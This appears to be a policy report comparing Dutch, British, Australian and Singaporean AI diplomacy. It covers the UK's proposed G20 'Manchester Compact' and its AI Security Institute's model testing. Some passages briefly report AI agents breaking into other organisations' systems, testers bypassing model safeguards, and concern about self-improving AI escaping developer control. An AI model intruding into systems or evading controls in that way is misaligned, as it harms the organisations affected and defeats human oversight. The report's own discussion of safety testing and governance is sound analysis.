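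The method has six steps. The Dutch would identify their strengths, select partners, find out what those partners need, compare rival offers from the United States and China, match supply with demand, and then keep the offer up to date. EU countries would specialise so that they did not all market the same products. Denmark might lead on governance, for example, and Germany on robotics. The plan builds on the EU Tech Business Offer but adds regulation and auditing, which would make it more useful against faulty systems than a sale of equipment.

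The offer's weakness is that it has to serve both European exporters and their customers. Heijmans and colleagues want to prevent lock-in to a single supplier and also to promote models from the French company Mistral. An Indonesian official could fairly ask how a Dutch adviser would react if a Chinese model best met Indonesia's needs. Open models make the offer more credible, because customers can adapt and run them without the seller.

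The cabinet adopted some of these ideas in July, including the training on standards and the interest in sectors where Dutch companies do well. It did not adopt the six steps or choose any of the four countries. Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), a comparison of British, Danish, French and Singaporean policy, had also advised the Netherlands to build on its specific strengths.

Harry Verweij, the first Dutch special envoy on AI, now has to find the partners. In April 2026, before the strategy appeared, he met officials and experts in Singapore, according to Netherlands and You's *Visit by Ambassador-at-Large for AI, H.E. Harry Verweij* (2026). The Dutch were still consulting other countries on their plans at the time. In an interview with the Dutch government, he describes his task as carrying out the strategy by strengthening cooperation, reducing dependencies and making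 sure that people develop and use AI responsibly.

Verweij is more direct than the strategy about access to AI models and their faults. He says that countries are already making strategic decisions about who gets the most advanced models, and that more autonomous systems show unpredictable behaviour "that even the developers themselves cannot fully explain". Asked what success would look like, he says he hopes that others will see the Netherlands as a constructive and reliable partner and that the Dutch will not have been naive. These hopes are reasonable for a diplomat, but parliament could hardly measure them. The strategy does not mention his post. It calls central coordination a condition for success but does not name the ministry that will provide it, so a foreign official with an urgent question about an AI system may still have to work out whom to contact.

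### The chairmanships of 2027 and 2029

In 2027 the Netherlands will chair the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, where the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies meet. The cabinet wants to use the position to persuade more countries to support its approach to AI, including the Council of Europe convention. The Dutch were among the first to test HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so they could show hesitant governments how much work an assessment takes.

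The cabinet could also promise to get the convention into force by the end of the Dutch chairmanship. In October 2026 it was still four ratifications short. Success would depend on other countries' parliaments and might not come, but the promise would make clear what the Netherlands was trying to do.

The Dutch EU presidency follows in 2029. The cabinet will use it, and the years before it, to give the EU a stronger common policy on AI towards other countries and technology companies. A presidency lets a government set priorities and steer negotiations for six months, but it has less influence on foreign policy because the High Representative chairs the foreign ministers' regular meetings. Since 2029 is also a long way off, the preparation probably matters more than the presidency, especially the Dutch plan to put AI into the EU's digital, cyber and defence partnerships now.

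### Since July 2026

The strategy has attracted little public argument, although AI itself has been debated. Drimble's *Aerdts* (2026) reports that on 31 August Aerdts was again looking for like-minded countries with which the Netherlands could lead in trustworthy AI. In September, Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, raised the future of AI in the annual debate on the government's plans. EenVandaag's *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf* (2026) reports that other politicians at first dismissed his worries.

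On 17 September, Prime Minister Jetten welcomed Dassen's proposal for a safety institute. He preferred to set one up with countries that already have one, including France, the United Kingdom and Germany, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026). He also planned to talk to like-minded countries around the UN General Assembly about much tighter rules for AI, without China or the United States. A joint institute could suit a small country, since experts in testing frontier models are scarce and expensive. The partners would still have to agree on who sees the test results and who pays.

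A week later the Dutch security services, police and public prosecutors jointly warned that AI was making cyberattacks larger and more complex. In the AIVD's *AI versnelt de dreiging* (2026), they told the leaders of organisations to prioritise cyber security. Line 3.4 covers this misuse of AI, though the warning is meant for a domestic audience.

Nicolaï's questions of 25 September address what the strategy leaves out. After several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, he asked whether the government still stood by its 2024 assessment that loss of control was very unlikely to affect national security. He also asked which Dutch and European authorities could detect, investigate and, if necessary, immediately stop a company's AI system that was acting on its own. In the House, Stoffer had asked about the dangers of advanced AI on 10 September, after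 public warnings from Anthropic researchers. Aerdts (2026) replied on 26 October in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s*.

On 6 November the cabinet complemented the July strategy with a 28-page vision for AI in Dutch society, *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (Dutch government, 2026). It fills a gap in the strategy by naming Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as middle powers with which the Netherlands wants to work, alongside other EU members. The United Kingdom was on the list a year earlier but is not among the four, although the cabinet is looking at Britain's AI Security Institute as a model for its own. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* that the Netherlands also wants "stable and predictable relations" with the United States and China.

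The November vision has one funding figure, €120 million for Dutch participation in an EU-wide AI project, which the government had already set aside in September. Dassen called the vision "a toothless tiger" and said AI could not be a top priority without a budget. His criticism applies at least as well to the July strategy, which includes no funding.

Despite Jetten's support, the cabinet was still only exploring a safety institute in November, as it had been in July. It has set a deadline of December 2026 for the next step, an advisory report. If the advisers favour an institute, ministers will have to decide whether to pay for it, and whether to build it alone or with the countries Jetten mentioned.

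## The United Kingdom: from testing models to a proposed G20 agreement

Other governments listen to the UK on AI in large part because of the AI Security Institute in London, which tests frontier models, sometimes before their developers release them. The Dutch cabinet is studying the institute as a template. Until recently, British ministers used it mostly for technical cooperation. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, wants to turn its work into a political agreement within the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

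### The written strategies

Britain has set out its current AI diplomacy in speeches, memorandums and press releases. The two formal strategies behind it predate most of the problems they would now have to cover.

A Conservative government published the *National Cyber Strategy 2022* in December 2021 and backed it with £2.6 billion over three years, which makes it a firmer commitment than most such strategies. Ministers wanted to develop cyber skills and companies, protect organisations at home, keep up in important technologies, gain influence abroad and act against hostile states and criminals. Abroad, they planned to work with allies, defend the UN's norms for cyberspace and help poorer countries build their own defences. But AI was only one of the important technologies they listed, alongside chips and quantum computing, and they paid little attention to the risk that AI systems might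 fail or act unpredictably.

The *International Technology Strategy* of March 2023 is the closest British counterpart to the US State Department's 2024 strategy. Ministers wanted the UK to be a technology superpower by 2030 and chose AI as one of five priority technologies. They planned to send more technology envoys abroad, set up a centre of expertise for developing countries and promote rules based on openness, responsibility, security and resilience. The strategy was published less than four months after ChatGPT's release and before the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park.

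Labour won power in July 2024, and its main documents on AI and cyber security have been about Britain itself. Clingendael describes the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 as the country's foundational AI strategy and as heavily focused on investment. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents the National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December 2026, as an upgrade of the country's own cyber defences. Foreign officials who want to know what Britain is asking of its partners on AI therefore have to start with its press releases, which are quicker to write and easier to abandon than a strategy.

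### The AI Security Institute as a diplomatic instrument

The government founded the institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit, and called it the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the science and technology department and studies how models might help attackers and how people might lose control of the models. *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025), a UK government statement to the UN Security Council, claimed that the institute had more dedicated researchers than any other country. But the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release, so it has to persuade companies and foreign governments to work with it.

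The UK's AI Security Institute works with other governments mostly through memorandums. It signed one with its American counterpart in April 2024 and made similar arrangements with Canada and Singapore. It also coordinates the international network of testing institutes, and the UK hosts the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its partners include Canada's institute, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The fund may help small countries more than another memorandum would, because their researchers can benefit from the findings even if their country has no testing institute.

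Agreements with companies are more delicate. In February 2025 the UK signed a memorandum with Anthropic that covered both the use of the company's models in public services and work with the institute, so the government could become a customer of a company whose products it examines. People also move between government and AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the role.

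A company can also withdraw access. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in 2026 to let the institute test its latest model before release. MPs then summoned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a hearing on 13 October to ask whether the law should require such tests. This is a concern for foreign partners too, because the institute can't warn them about the risks of a model it hasn't tested.

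The institute's most widely available product is Inspect, a software platform for testing what a model can do. The institute released it for free in May 2024, and Clingendael lists start-ups, academics, AI developers and foreign governments among its intended users. Testers in different countries who run the same test on Inspect can compare their results without first having to agree on a method. The country that writes the software also gains some influence over what others measure.

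The British and American institutes went further in late 2024 and jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Anthropic gave both institutes access for a limited period, and they ran separate but complementary tests of the model's knowledge of biology, skill at cyberattacks, ability to write software and do AI research, and the strength of its safeguards. They also compared it with earlier models, including one of OpenAI's.

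On the British apprentice-level cyber challenges, the new model succeeded 36% of the time, against 29% for the best older model. On the American institute's 40 public challenges, its success rate was 32.5%, slightly below the best older model's 35%. Either institute working alone might have drawn too simple a conclusion about whether the new model was better at hacking than its predecessors. Both institutes found that testers could usually get round the safeguards.

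That model is long obsolete, but the procedure is still a good example of what partners can do together. It was weak because it depended entirely on the company's consent. The institutes had no power to hold back the release, whatever they found.

Outsiders disagree about how far this kind of work can take the UK. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that the institute gives Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy". It also recommends pooling technology with countries that have similar needs, because trying to be self-sufficient would be hopeless. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, reports that the institute keeps Britain in touch with both the United States and China, but that its position is becoming more delicate as calls for regulation grow. Regulating companies sometimes means annoying them, which the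 institute has reasons to avoid because it depends on them to grant access voluntarily.

### Paris and the turn towards Washington

In February 2025 around 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit. The United States refused to sign, and so did the United Kingdom, even though it had started the summits fifteen months earlier.

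Accounts differ on why Britain did not sign the declaration. Clingendael writes that the UK cited a risk that overregulation would stifle innovation, which was the argument Vice President JD Vance made for the United States in Paris. But the BBC reported at the time that the British government said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. Ministers also said they would sign only what was in the national interest, and pointed out that Britain had joined other initiatives at the summit on sustainability and cyber security.

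The government said it wanted a more demanding text. The declaration was vague, but Britain had signed vague texts on AI before and did not publish the wording it wanted, which made its objection harder to believe. Its wish to stay close to the new American administration probably played some part, though ministers denied this.

Three days after the Paris summit closed, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Clingendael notes that the change came during the Munich Security Conference and suggests that ministers wanted to avoid offending Washington by seeming to judge questions of free expression. The institute kept its staff and most of its research. In practice, partners such as Canada or the EU's AI Office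 lost a British institute that would test for discrimination with them.

In September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit, Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a legally non-binding memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. It provides for the British and American testing institutes to work on measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most capable models and exchange staff. That December, the United States suspended work on the deal because it was unhappy with progress in wider trade talks, the *Financial Times* reported. Because cooperation on AI safety was now part of a broader deal, either government could hold it up over an unrelated dispute.

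Clingendael describes the British approach up to the spring of 2026 as laissez-faire. Ministers had put several bills on hold, including one to create a central AI authority. They used their post-Brexit freedom to regulate less than the EU and to attract investors, many of them American. Clingendael says this approach brings growth but warns that it puts control over British data at risk.

### Burnham changes his mind

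Burnham took office without a plan for AI diplomacy. Shortly beforehand, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. The American order on Anthropic's models had alarmed AI experts in other countries, who were urging their governments to act, but Britain was preoccupied with its change of prime minister.

By September he was telling reporters that warnings from people who knew the technology had made him think again. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he did not want to be a "doom-monger", but believed that the institute's expertise, and Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China, would let it act as an "honest broker".

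In his first speech to the UN General Assembly, on 22 September, he argued that elected governments should take the fundamental decisions about AI, and said Britain would make the subject central to its G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, covering transparency and safety. His model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments used the G20 to agree on common principles and then put them into effect at home.

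Koopman reports that Trump, speaking a few hours earlier, rejected attempts to create a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said that America would "encourage it, not rein it in". Yet the British and American governments had just begun a military partnership on AI and autonomy, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026). A taskforce in the British defence ministry will work with the Pentagon's AI office on aims that include protecting critical infrastructure and detecting threats at sea and in the air. A neutral mediator between Washington and Beijing would not normally develop military AI with one of them, and Chinese diplomats will probably notice that Britain is doing so.

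The G20 plan stayed vague for two months. In a written parliamentary question, the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins asked whether the presidency would cover the security of AI models, AI-assisted cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure (Collins and Elmore, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office on 27 November, confirmed none of the three and promised full details of the government's priorities after the G20 summit in Miami in December. The prime minister announced the main priority on 30 November.

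### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that the world was approaching a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He proposed that the G20 agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, whose core principle would be that people must always keep control of AI systems. G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester in November 2027.

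His concern was a process explained in the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day. AI companies already use AI agents to write code, repair research systems and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. Better AI can do more of this research, which in turn produces better AI. If the process no longer needed people at all, it would be recursive self-improvement. The institute considers it uncertain how fast and how far this will go, and gives reasons why progress might slow. But if development speeds up, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has measured them or tested a defence.

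The AI Security Institute (2026) had briefed Burnham on these risks in a four-page letter the day before. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, as writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

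The prime minister's announcement contains four "guardrails". The table shows what they would require and what negotiators would still have to settle.

| Guardrail | What it asks for | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | How a developer proves this, and whether it must stop if it can't |
| Openness | Developers share what they know about risks and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, how soon to report it and to whom |
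| Independent checks | Outside experts can check how developers manage the risks | Who chooses the experts, and whether they see a model before release |
| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Who counts as a bad actor, and what happens to models anyone can download |

Governments would make the agreement, but most of these duties would fall on companies, and the announcement gives states little else to do. States would presumably have to receive the incident reports, warn the public and deal with a developer that refused to cooperate, but Burnham has not proposed any of this in detail.

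The guardrail on human control is the most important and the hardest to apply. If the institute is right that nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend, no frontier developer can fully meet it today. Governments could take the guardrail literally and restrict the development of more capable systems until better methods exist, or they could treat it as an aim and ask developers only to show that they are trying. The United States would almost certainly refuse the first option, and the second would change very little. A middle option, such as requiring a person to approve certain steps when AI does AI research, is so far only a possibility.

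Incident reporting looks easier because governments could agree on a form, a deadline and a list of contacts without settling the deeper arguments about AI. The most important choice is who receives the reports. If an American company's AI agent damaged a hospital system in Canada, a confidential report to Washington would do little for the hospital. The compact asks developers only to be "quick", whereas Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services such as health, energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours.

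Burnham is offering the institute's services for independent checks. Companies can ask it to evaluate their models, and other countries can use its expertise to help make frontier models safe. The offer is generous to countries with no testers of their own, and it builds on something that works. But the institute is part of a government that wants investment from the same companies, and some G20 members may not regard it as independent. It would help if several institutes shared the work, as the British and Americans did in 2024.

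The compact mainly addresses faulty systems and, in its last guardrail, misuse. None of the four guardrails deals with dependence, so they wouldn't help a country that lost access to an American model overnight, as foreign customers did in June. Burnham may have left this out to make the US more likely to agree, but many other G20 members care about supply at least as much as about safety.

On the scale of commitment, the proposal is strong on procedure. It makes the institute responsible for publishing details of new international standards before the Miami summit, and it has a target date in November 2027. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement sets aside no money for the compact or for helping other countries carry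 it out.

Burnham discussed the risks with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind before the announcement, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Prime Minister's Office does not report that any of them, or any other government, has accepted the four guardrails. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and very tight deadlines.

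### An agreement first and a law later

When members of the Liaison Committee asked whether there would be a British AI bill, Burnham answered that common international principles should come first. There are fair reasons for this order. Most frontier developers are abroad, and a British law would reach them mainly through what they sell in the UK. A company that disliked the law could delay releasing its models there, or not release them at all. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that an international agreement could give companies working in several countries a common basis for national rules. Ministers would also avoid passing a law in 2027 that they then had to rewrite after Manchester.

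In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for comprehensive AI legislation, with duties that grow with the risk a system presents, stronger independent oversight and more transparency. The government replied on 20 November that existing specialist regulators would continue to play their part. Data protection, equality and consumer law already apply to businesses that use AI, but a data protection regulator is poorly placed to judge whether a frontier model can escape its developer's control. Ten days later, the prime minister called that risk a tipping point.

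Burnham conceded part of the objection, telling MPs that the cyber security bill gives ministers a way to add requirements but doesn't fully deal with AI. He also accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the 2027 summit because the technology is moving so fast. But the government has set no timetable for an AI bill.

His comparison with 2008 supports the committee more than it supports him. The G20 could act on the financial crisis because its members already had bank regulators with the legal powers to enforce what governments agreed, and because many banks needed public money to survive. Britain has no equivalent power over AI developers, and they are not seeking bailouts. A short law could require developers to give the institute access to a frontier model before releasing it in the UK. The law would not need to settle every question about AI, and it would give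 the honest broker something to offer other countries besides advice. Some companies might delay their British releases, so the law would work better if the EU or Japan adopted the same requirement.

### What could the G20 agree on?

The G20 is a sensible forum for the proposed agreement because it includes the United States, China and the EU, and nearly every frontier developer is based in a member country. It also has a better record on AI than its reputation suggests. In *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, Turobov (2025) studied nine years of G20 documents and found that the group's approach to AI governance stayed cooperative from one presidency to the next.

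The G20's latest agreement takes a different approach from Burnham's plan, though. Its ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in early September 2026, chaired by the United States, and called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. Under the accompanying Carolina Principles, governments would apply each sector's existing rules where they can, and make new ones only for problems those rules can't address. The ministers expected consumers to decide which AI models best meet their needs "through free market competition". They also launched an AI Prosperity Compact, a voluntary scheme for training workers that doesn't deal with AI safety.

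Britain agreed to all of this less than three weeks before Burnham's speech at the UN. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying, "We had all 20 countries agree." In TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argues that governments should not treat every new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem". Burnham's case depends on the claim that AI that builds its own successors is a problem of that kind.

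The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a text. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* points out that a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than countries with none, and that a final statement with no mention of AI governance would suit the American argument. China can also object to parts of a text. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that China accepted the Chapel Hill text but only part of a separate statement by finance ministers.

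The G20 could go ahead with an agreement even if either the United States or China stayed out. Its leaders adopted a declaration with passages on AI in Johannesburg in November 2025 although the United States took no part, as the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes. But a safety agreement without the United States would leave out the government with the most power over frontier developers, and one without China would give American companies a good excuse to ignore it.

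There are still a few openings for agreement. The ministers in Chapel Hill encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI", which is roughly what the testing institutes do. They also left room for new rules on problems that existing ones cannot address. The United States and China have already agreed once on human control, in their 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. A Manchester text could plausibly contain a general sentence on human control, a common format for reporting incidents and support for shared testing methods. This would go slightly further than principles, and all of it would probably be voluntary.

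A requirement to let foreign experts examine unreleased models is much less likely. American officials would see a risk to trade secrets, and Chinese officials would be unlikely to welcome British testers with defence ties to Washington. The G20 also has no permanent staff to check whether members keep their promises. South Korea takes over the presidency in 2028 and has its own testing institute, so it might at least continue the work.

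If the United States or China refuses, Britain could seek a smaller agreement with the EU and countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. Together they are a market few developers would want to lose, and they could all demand the same incident reports and access for testers. But they would need domestic laws to do this, and Burnham has put off Britain's law until after the agreement.

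## Australia and Singapore: regional cooperation in Asia and the Pacific

Australia is a member of the G20, where Britain hopes to agree its compact, but Singapore is not. Neither country has a company that builds frontier models. Both belong to the network of institutes that test advanced AI, but they do much of their cyber diplomacy with South-East Asia and the Pacific, by training officials, sending experts and hosting meetings. In October 2026 ministers from both countries cited AI-driven attacks as a reason for more regional cooperation. Most of the money they have promised their neighbours is still for general cyber security.

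### Two Australian strategies

Australia's most recent strategy written specifically for technology diplomacy is the International Cyber and Critical Tech Engagement Strategy of April 2021. Its three pillars are values, security and prosperity, and it came with a package of support for the region, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Launch of Australia’s International Cyber and Critical Technology Engagement Strategy*. The Australian Government's *Australia's international cyber and critical technology engagement strategy* lists AI as a "critical technology" alongside 5G, quantum computing and synthetic biology, and defines critical technologies as those that can advance or endanger national interests. The definition is broad enough to include AI risk, but the government wrote it more than a year and a half before ChatGPT's release.

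In practice, the Cyber Security Strategy 2023–2030, a mainly domestic plan, has replaced the 2021 strategy as the document Australian diplomats work under. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Ambassador for Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology* (2025), which announced Jessica Hunter's appointment to that role, called AI a foreign policy priority and placed her work under the 2023 strategy. The foreign ministry, DFAT, also bases its position in international forums on that strategy, according to its *Multilateral Engagement*. A foreign official looking for Australia's plans on AI therefore has to start with the 2023 strategy.

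The 2023 strategy has six "cyber shields", the last of which covers the region and international rules. The government is carrying out the strategy in three phases. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Horizon 2 Action Plan* (2026), which covers the second phase from 2026 to 2028, treats AI mostly as a tool for attackers and reports that they used it in 16% of data breaches in 2024. Only one of its actions involves working with foreign partners on AI. Under that action, Home Affairs will work with "trusted public and private partners" to understand AI threats and will lead the AI working group of the Five Country Ministerial, a meeting of the security ministers of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

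This action is in the middle of the scale of commitment. It has a lead department and many contributing agencies, but no date, no budget and no product that the working group must deliver.

The Australian government will also assess whether its crisis management framework could handle a major AI incident, and it will work with regulators and companies to learn of more AI incidents in critical infrastructure. Both actions are sensible, but they apply only within Australia.

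The plan's summary also promises to keep the country ahead of AI threats "through the Australian AI Safety Institute" and refers to two actions. Only one of them mentions the institute, and it gives the institute the task of setting out what the government expects from data centre developers, which is necessary but very different from testing models.

### What the regional money buys

Australia helps its neighbours through a programme called SEA-PAC Cyber. The foreign ministry (DFAT) describes the programme's three parts in *Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology*.

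| Part | Region | Money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber RAPID teams | Pacific | A$26.2 million | Experts from government and companies who help in a cyber crisis when a Pacific government asks |
| Modernisation | Pacific | A$16.7 million | Finding weak points such as outdated hardware, and trying out safer technology |
| Partnerships | South-East Asia | A$4.5 million | Practice in handling incidents, and advice on preventing them |

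DFAT puts the programme at A$43.2 million until 2028, although the parts add up to A$47.4 million. By either total, about nine-tenths of the money goes to the Pacific. That is fair because a small island government may have only a few specialists and little chance of hiring more during an attack, while Indonesia and Malaysia have national cyber agencies.

The money is for cyber security in general. DFAT's description of the programme does not mention AI, and neither do the regional actions in the Home Affairs plan, which mostly promise to "continue" or "maintain" existing work. The amounts for modernisation and for South-East Asia have not changed since the government announced them in DFAT's *2023-2030 Cyber Security Strategy*, so they predate the AI incidents that now worry ministers. The government has since promised another A$89.3 million over four years, according to the Australian Department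 of Home Affairs' *Securing our future*, but that money is for the second phase's main priorities as a whole. For the Pacific crisis team, the action plan refers to a framework for deploying "our limited resources".

General help still covers part of the AI problem. Home Affairs reports that attacks on routers, modems and private networks rose from 3% to 22% of the total between 2023 and 2024. If Australia helps a Pacific ministry replace an old router, it removes a vulnerability that either a person or an AI agent could have found. The programme does much less for a ministry whose own AI system gives wrong answers or whose supplier cuts it off.

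Australia discusses AI threats with four close intelligence partners and helps most of its neighbours with basic cyber security. Its plan includes no action to tell those neighbours what the five countries learn. Much of that material will be secret, but publishing a short version of the working group's advice would take little effort.

### How Singapore gets others to use its methods

Singapore has about six million people and can't offer other countries its own frontier models or threaten to withhold chips from them. It tries to gain influence by making things other governments and companies would rather adopt than develop themselves, such as test software, guidelines and research agendas, and by hosting the meetings where people discuss them. Clingendael notes that Singapore does this with limited resources and concentrates on a few niches.

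Singapore's best-known testing tool is AI Verify, which the government introduced in 2022 and later released as free, open-source software. A company runs technical tests on its own AI system, for example to check whether it treats groups of people differently or makes mistakes when the data change slightly. The company then answers questions about how it manages the system, and the software combines the test results and answers in a report. Project Moonshot, which followed in 2024, runs similar tests on large language models, including attempts to bypass their safeguards.

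AI Verify is appealing largely because it sets no pass mark, so a foreign company or regulator can use it without accepting Singapore's view of what is fair or safe. Singapore has also mapped it onto the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so companies don't have to do the same work twice. But companies test their own products and decide what to test and whether to publish the results, and a good report doesn't prove that a system is safe.

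In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator also invited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four language models, in English and in their own languages. This work involves the region in testing, which is useful because developers in California are unlikely to notice every insult or stereotype that a model produces in Thai or Vietnamese. It requires very little computing power, and it deals with faulty AI systems, which regional cyber programmes rarely do.

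The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, of May 2025, was a more ambitious attempt at influence. It came out of a conference the month before, where more than 100 participants from 11 countries included researchers from leading American companies and from Chinese institutions. They sorted research on AI safety into three areas:

- assessing risks, for example by measuring what a model can do and how much harm it could cause;
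- developing systems that do what people intend and are hard to misuse;
- controlling systems after release, by monitoring them and stepping in when something goes wrong.

For diplomats, the document's most useful idea is that some safety research is worth sharing even among rivals. A developer gains little by keeping secret a better way to detect a dangerous fault, since an accident at one company would hurt the others too. Officials in Washington and Beijing could fund such research for the same reason, even if they agreed on nothing else.

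The name "consensus" overstates the agreement, because the researchers who reached it cannot commit their governments or, in most cases, their employers. The document sets priorities but does not assign anyone to fund them. As a small country, Singapore benefits partly from having been the host. Few other governments could have brought American and Chinese experts together for this purpose in 2025, and Singapore can invite them again.

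### The ASEAN guide on AI

Singapore's most important regional forum is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose eleven members range in wealth from Singapore to Laos and Timor-Leste. ASEAN digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics at a meeting in Singapore in February 2024.

The guide is mainly for organisations that develop or use AI, and it does not cover military uses. It has seven principles, including transparency, fairness, security and accountability, and explains how to apply them in four areas. Under the guide, an organisation should put particular people in charge of AI and its risks, and decide how closely people need to supervise a system based on how likely and how serious the harm could be. It should also check its data, keep testing the system in use, tell customers that it uses AI and give them a way to respond.

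Under this approach, a shop could let AI recommend shoes by itself, while a hospital would leave the final diagnosis to a doctor. The guide includes a risk assessment form and examples from companies, which should help managers who have never assessed AI risk.

The guide gives governments softer advice, recommending that they train people, invest in research, encourage companies to use tools for responsible AI and make the public more aware of the technology's effects. It isn't binding on governments or companies. Nobody checks whether members follow it, and those that ignore it don't have to explain why. Because ASEAN decides by consensus and its members have very different political systems, a binding text would probably have taken years and might have contained even less.

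The guide is also good evidence of Singapore's influence, because its four areas are the same as those in the framework for companies that Singapore published in 2019 and revised in 2020. The guide made Singapore's method the reference for a region of nearly 700 million people. ASEAN added a second guide on generative AI in 2025, with more on risks such as false answers and deepfakes.

Neither guide provides for cooperation after an accident. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in Malaysia, the guide would help the company using it to review its procedures, but it would not oblige Malaysia to warn Thailand, or the developer to warn anyone. The regional AI safety network that Malaysia proposed when it chaired ASEAN in 2025 would be better suited to such warnings.

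Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027 and could take this further. Goh (2026), in *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*, reports that Singapore wants to bring members' approaches to AI governance closer together, make it easier to move data across borders and help smaller firms. The first aim covers AI risk at least in part. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, describes the year as chair as an opportunity to strengthen the region's digital resilience through joint work on cyber security. It also discusses the region's scam centres, which have brought diplomatic pressure from China and the United States. For many ASEAN governments, scams are a more urgent AI problem than a frontier model that escapes its developer's control.

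### From an announcement to a workshop

Both countries rely most on capacity building. Singapore does much of it at the ASEAN-Singapore Cybersecurity Centre of Excellence, which trains officials from the region. Singapore also runs a programme for UN member states with the UN's disarmament office, and *Singapore International Cyber Week 2025* (2025) reports that the two sides extended it to 2028. Australia and Singapore signed a renewed memorandum on cyber security at the centre in February 2026, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore renews MoU with Australia to enhance Cyber Security Cooperation* (2026).

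Teo (2025), in *Opening remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at ASEAN Ministerial Conference*, told the region's ministers on 22 October 2025 that Singapore would work with Microsoft on AI and train cyber security leaders from South-East Asia and the Pacific. Singapore International Cyber Week's *SICW 2025 Shapes the Next Era of Cybersecurity* (2025) added that the centre and Microsoft would discuss new threats, particularly AI and online scams, at a roundtable, and that the first leadership workshop for Pacific states would follow that December.

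The roundtable took place at the centre in 2025. The following April, Ong (2026) cited it in *Cyber public private partnerships* as an example of why Singapore is well placed to be the region's training hub. Ong is an assistant chief executive of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, and so has an interest in presenting the roundtable favourably. It probably gave officials a better idea of how criminals use AI, and a contact at Microsoft. To find out whether it made their countries safer, someone would have to ask the participants a year later whether they had changed their procedures and whether they had called the contact.

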